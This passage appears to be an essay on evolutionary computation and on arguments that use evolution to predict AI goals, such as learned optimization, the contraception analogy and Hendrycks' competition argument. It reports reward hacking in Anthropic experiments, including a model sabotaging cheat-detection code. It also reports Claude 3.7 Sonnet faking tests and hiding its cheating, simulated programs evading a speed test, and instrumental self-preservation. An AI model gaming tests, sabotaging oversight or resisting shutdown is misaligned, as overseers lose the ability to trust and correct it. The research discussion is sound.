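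Even so, the result counts against the claim that a score alone can't guide a search to anything difficult. Small changes to a network's numbers usually change its play only a little, so there were fewer mesas. The opponents also came from the same population and improved along with it, so the networks faced something like the gradually harder problems Minsky had recommended.

### What natural evolution shows

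A program that plays checkers is still very far from a mind. The argument for going further was that natural evolution had produced minds without a designer, so a simulation of evolution should be able to do the same. If a computer can reproduce whatever matters in the natural process, the project is possible in principle, but it might need more computation than anyone could supply.

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a gap in the argument. Everyone who asks how easily minds evolve lives on a planet where they did, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. If the figure were one in a billion, a faithful simulation of a single planet's history would almost certainly produce no intelligent creatures.

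Shulman and Bostrom thought part of the argument could be saved. Octopuses and crows developed complex behavior in lineages that separated from the human one long ago. This suggests that the later steps toward intelligence were not extremely unlikely, given an ancestor with a simple nervous system. It is weaker evidence about the steps that led to that ancestor, since no observer on Earth would exist without them. How much of the argument survives also depends on how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, which philosophers dispute.

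Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She multiplied the roughly one billion years since the first nervous systems by the number of animals alive at a time and by the computation each animal's neurons perform, taking a tiny worm as typical. The result was about 10⁴¹ operations. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about three million billion years to perform them.

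Cotra gave this estimate a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast, which is now six years old. The estimate covers nervous systems but not the environments that determined which animals survived, and a simulation would need some version of those too. The computation required could also be much lower, though nobody knows by how much, because an experimenter can select for intelligence directly, as Turing had pointed out, while natural selection favored reproduction.

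### Prediction without mutation

AI developers found a method that needs less computation than evolution. Today's language models learn mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters in the direction that reduces its measured error. In the first and largest stage of training, they learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This closely resembles the task Fogel gave his machines. There is no evidence that he influenced the choice, and the idea was older than his work. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published experiments in 1951 in which people guessed the next letter of an English text.

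Fogel's program searched by making a random change and getting back a single score. Gradient descent instead calculates which way to move every parameter, and by how much, all at once. In a model with a billion parameters, a random change typically goes about 1/30,000 of its length in the most useful direction, so the calculation saves a very large number of trials.

The scoring is also different. A finite-state machine's guess was right or wrong, but a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If training raises the probability of the correct token from 10 percent to 10.1 percent, the measured error falls slightly and the next adjustment can build on that. An improvement that small would usually not have changed the score under Fogel's all-or-nothing scoring.

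Gradient descent is a kind of hill-climbing, and in 1961 Minsky did not expect such methods to be central to intelligent machines. He wrongly predicted that brain-like networks with little built-in structure would "never threaten to compete with their more deliberately designed contemporaries". His warning about mesas has held up better, because gradient descent works where small changes have small, measurable effects.

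Some researchers have gone back to random changes for part of the training. Xin Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made about thirty randomly altered copies of a language model at a time, scored their answers, and moved the model's parameters toward the alterations that scored well. On a puzzle where the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to a given number, this worked better than standard reinforcement learning, even for models with billions of parameters. So few copies were enough for so many parameters because gradient descent had already trained these models, and the random changes only had to improve a model that worked.

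### Mutations written by a language model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), evolves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and another that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and prompts a language model to improve it, including other successful programs in the prompt. It then runs and scores the new version, stores it if it is promising, and repeats the process.

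In one result, AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The new method saves more on large matrices, because one can split them into blocks and apply it repeatedly.

AlphaEvolve keeps Fogel's cycle of variation, scoring and selection but replaces blind mutation with changes proposed by a language model. The model has learned from a great deal of human code, so it can make sensible changes to several lines together, where a random mutation would nearly always break the program. Such changes offer a way across the mesas, and the model's role is close to that of Turing's experimenter, who thinks up the next mutation. Selection still helped, since the results were worse when the developers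 made the model start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes.

AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software used to train Gemini, the family of language models that writes its mutations, and so cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. This is a small example of machines helping to make better machines, as Good had expected.

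## Evolution as an analogy for how AI systems acquire goals

Fogel used evolution to build machines that predict well. Some later writers have used it to predict what goals AI systems will have, and they have made two separate arguments. The first concerns a single training process. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so training an AI system to do one thing might produce a system with a different goal. The second is that when many AI systems compete, those that spread furthest will tend to be selfish or hungry for power. This could happen even if every developer's training worked as intended.

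### The argument from contraception

The example comes from Robert Wright's book on evolutionary psychology, *The Moral Animal*. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), Wright explained that natural selection got people to reproduce mainly by making them love sex, and then love the children who arrived nine months later, rather than by giving them an overwhelming conscious desire for children. This faltered only when contraception let people have sex without having children.

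Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) applied the example to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because its designer looked for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap has no aim of its own. If an optimizer's objective came from training rather than from a programmer, the system has a learned goal.

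With that distinction, the argument has five steps:

1. Selection acts on what organisms do, whatever their reasons for doing it.
2. Simple drives that usually lead to reproduction, such as a taste for sugar, therefore spread more easily than a desire to pass on genes, which requires a brain that understands genes.
3. An organism that can plan uses its intelligence to satisfy the drives it has.
4. New options, such as contraception and junk food, let it satisfy those drives without leaving more descendants.
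5. Training also acts on what an AI system does, so a capable system may acquire drives that match its training objective only in situations like those it trained in.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction, gave the argument a chapter in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, illustrates the second step with squirrels. A squirrel that stored nuts for the sake of its genes would have to understand winter, food and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winter long before any could have understood this, so squirrels have an urge to hide nuts instead. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that chatbots acquired a similar urge to flatter because training often rewarded it, and that the urge persists even when a user is losing touch with reality.

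Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler example of the last step. Suppose a system learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and every door is red. It would get the same score whether it had learned to seek doors or to seek red things. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and red objects, where a system that sought red things would navigate just as skillfully but go to the red objects instead of the doors.

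They also offered a model of why training might produce a system that plans at all. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply *P* bits, and the system will face *N* kinds of situation that each need a different response. If training builds in all the responses, each one gets *P*/*N* bits. Training could instead spend *f*(*x*) bits on a system that can do *x* bits of searching for itself. Each situation then gets

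(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

because the system can direct its whole search at whatever situation it meets. For example, if every bit of search costs ten bits to build, a system that searches does better once there are more than ten kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model, but it explains why they expected learned goals in systems that deal with the varied real world and not in a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

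*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that human beings are an example of failure. It points out that human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes in the world, which is a success by something like evolution's measure. But this success doesn't show that people want to spread their genes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether parents care that their children have genomes, and whether they would think almost everything of value was lost if their children could move to silicon.

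Yudkowsky and Soares also report an informal poll on another page of the book's website. They asked whether people would pay a dollar for a million children born next year to each carry one of their chromosomes. Of the more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 percent said no. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has. But a child gets only 23 from each parent, so the offer is equivalent to about 43,000 children, which makes the refusals even more striking. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

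### Does gradient descent work like evolution?

Hubinger and colleagues did not expect their comparison with evolution to survive intense scrutiny, and the AI researcher Quintin Pope has since scrutinized it. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to a prediction that AI systems' abilities would suddenly outgrow their training, as human abilities outgrew evolution, but its main point also applies to goals. Animals take a great many learning steps in their lifetimes, but in his account this learning dies with them, and natural selection only slightly changes which traits are common in the next generation. It selects genomes, which set up a brain and its rewards, and the brain then learns. Gradient descent adjusts the mind itself, meaning the parameters that produce each answer. Steven Byrnes likewise wrote, in a reply to *Natural selection vs gradient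 descent*, that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. If they are right, gradient descent is more like a person's learning than like the evolution of the species.

According to a summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argued that humans use contraception because their ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a reward to it. Today's language models do have concepts such as honesty and human welfare, which training could make part of their motives. His explanation of contraception is incomplete, because people have long understood what grandchildren are, and wanting as many as possible would have served their genes well, yet evolution did not make that their main goal.

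Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from evolution but draw a gloomier conclusion from the difference. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the 405 billion parameters of the language model Llama 3.1 405B take up roughly a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. They argue that the genome's small size forced natural selection to favor simple solutions, and that the simplest way to make people who looked like good friends was to make people who really were. Gradient descent, they argue, has room for a huge number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a model that behaves like a friend without being one.

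The small genome may also have encouraged planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that an ability to plan is a compact substitute for a long list of responses, so it would have helped evolution fit a brain's design into DNA. Gradient descent doesn't have this constraint, so it might be less likely than evolution to produce learned goals, and also less likely to produce humane ones. Nobody in this exchange measured either effect.

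Pope and his co-author Nora Belrose also argued that because developers have access to every parameter of an AI system, they can control it more easily than evolution controlled people. Soares answered in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that there is a huge gap between having the parameters and understanding what goes on in them. A commenter, evidently Pope, replied that this missed the point, because a method that can directly adjust the parameters controls a system better than one that has access only to its behavior, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works.

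This is a real advantage, but gradient descent is precise only in following the score. In the maze with red doors, seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same score, so more precision would not favor one over the other. Adding mazes with blue doors would help. Developers can do this, unlike evolution, but they have to think of it before the system meets a blue door somewhere important.

Pope concluded that evolution should not count as evidence in forecasts of a sudden leap in AI abilities, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from comparable cases. Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else, but not how often this happens, because it is a single case and evolution differs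 from AI training in ways that probably matter.

### What training has produced

Experiments on AI systems are better evidence. Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported one in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the test program exit with a signal of success before any test could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating.

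The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

This supports the argument from contraception, since the model was scored on passing tests but acquired a wider tendency that no one had scored. The resemblance to human evolution is loose, however. The model seems to have connected cheating with other bad conduct, which it could have learned to do from human writing, whereas humans kept old drives after their surroundings changed.

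A simple change to the training instructions also reduced the other misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, and it still cheated more than 99 percent of the time. This gives some support to Pope's view that developers have tools evolution lacked, because natural selection has no way to convey to an organism what a reward means. However, the researchers had to know about the cheating to write the instruction.

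Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI system with strange motives could still be safe if its aims were more limited. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares's worries apply most to systems that pursue long-term goals as hard as they can, and that developers do not need to build such systems. His reply does not refute the argument from contraception, but it makes the conclusion less alarming if developers can keep the systems' aims limited.

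### The argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and selection, which do not require genes or living things. He argued that AI agents will differ because companies want them for different jobs, that new agents will resemble the ones developers copied or modified, and that customers will adopt some more than others.

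Evolution of this kind could be fast. If companies replaced their agents every week, the 73 generations that the rare variant needed in the animal example would take less than a year and a half.

Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has every option the law-abiding one has, plus illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Less caring agents may drive agents that care about people out of the market, even if some developers build them. This can happen even when training gives every company the agent it asked for.

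Hendrycks calls an AI system's behavior "selfish" if it helps the system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. This definition is very broad: he says a system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, applies the word to systems that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable ones. Selfish AI in this sense is almost certain, but it can fall far short of deceiving its owners and seizing power.

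In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that this need not make them selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, often killing a dog that attacks people or preventing it from breeding. Selection reliably favors selfishness when nobody chooses who reproduces. Under domestication, people control reproduction, so the outcome depends on what they want. Similarly, OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing for resources. Turing had also imagined an experimenter in the role of natural selection.

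Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could do the same with AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that it would be gravely dangerous if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money.

The harder problem for them is market competition, which can lead to results nobody chose. They answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite commercial pressure. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines, and regulators impose standards. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are obscure, although breeders managed for centuries without understanding the genes they were selecting.

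Their comparison works best where buyers can see the harm. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a customer may never discover that a program's tests were fake. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how users found in February 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard programming problems. One user reported that it apologized when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. Developers who, like breeders, select only against the cheating they notice may be selecting for cheating that is harder to detect.

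Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this objection in which an AI system understands how people are selecting and hides its selfishness. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. An older experiment suggests otherwise. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues describe it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of cases in which simulated evolution surprised its experimenters.

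Charles Ofria was studying small computer programs that copied themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system put each new mutant in a separate test environment, measured its speed there, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a time and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognize them and stop copying while they were present. Ofria then varied the inputs at random. In response, the programs evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking the speed of whole lineages outside the test.

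Ofria's programs had no intentions and could not have known they were being tested. The test deleted programs that showed their speed, so selection favored fast programs that appeared slow during the test. This supports the argument from competition by showing that selection can defeat a breeder's test even when the programs aren't selfish to begin with. But the programs reproduced by themselves, and Ofria controlled only the deletions, so they were closer to feral animals than to dogs. The experiment is a better guide to what AI systems might do if they could copy themselves than to what happens when a company decides which model to release.

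### Where Fogel's machines fit

These later arguments do not seem to draw on Fogel's work. Hubinger and colleagues do not cite him. Boudry and Friederich mention genetic algorithms and evolutionary robotics but do not discuss him, and neither do Yudkowsky and Soares in their online comparison of natural selection with gradient descent. All of them took their examples mainly from biology. Fogel's experiments are still a useful test of their claims, because he evolved machines under a rule that anyone can read.

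In those experiments, the payoff function played the role of reproductive success in nature, but the machines did not represent it. They only looked up entries in a table, without comparing options or calculating a score. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns a separate output for every input can never be an optimizer. Fogel's predictors were close to this, although their states gave them some memory. Like the bottle cap, they did what they had been selected to do without having it as a goal.

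The machines' failures fit this description. When the researchers reversed the symbols in the middle of a run, machines that had suited the old pattern predicted the new one badly. They were not succeeding at something else, as a person who uses contraception does while failing by evolution's standard. Some machines did exploit the payoff function by calling every number "not prime", but this was a mismatch between what the researchers wanted and the rule they had written, which was the danger Wiener had warned about, rather than between the rule and a learned goal.

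Fogel's control experiments came closer to goal-directed behavior, because the program used an evolved model to search for the input that would produce a desired output. But the researchers had written the search and supplied the objective, so the program did not learn this goal either.

Fogel's machines met all three of Lewontin's conditions but did not evolve selfish behavior. His program did all the copying, by a standard the experimenter had chosen, which is an unusually pure form of domestication. Barricelli's numbers, which copied themselves and at first had no task, developed parasites. This contrast fits Boudry and Friederich's claim that the control of reproduction matters most, but both systems were so simple that they provide only weak evidence about advanced AI.

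Fogel and his co-authors imagined experimenters assigning self-preservation as a goal. Hendrycks expects AI agents to acquire it without being assigned it, because they cannot achieve their other goals if they stop running. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already made this point in 2008. Boudry and Friederich mention it but leave it aside because it doesn't depend on natural selection. An experimenter who had assigned self-preservation could remove it by rewriting the payoff function, but if it arose as a means to some other goal, it wouldn't be in the payoff function.
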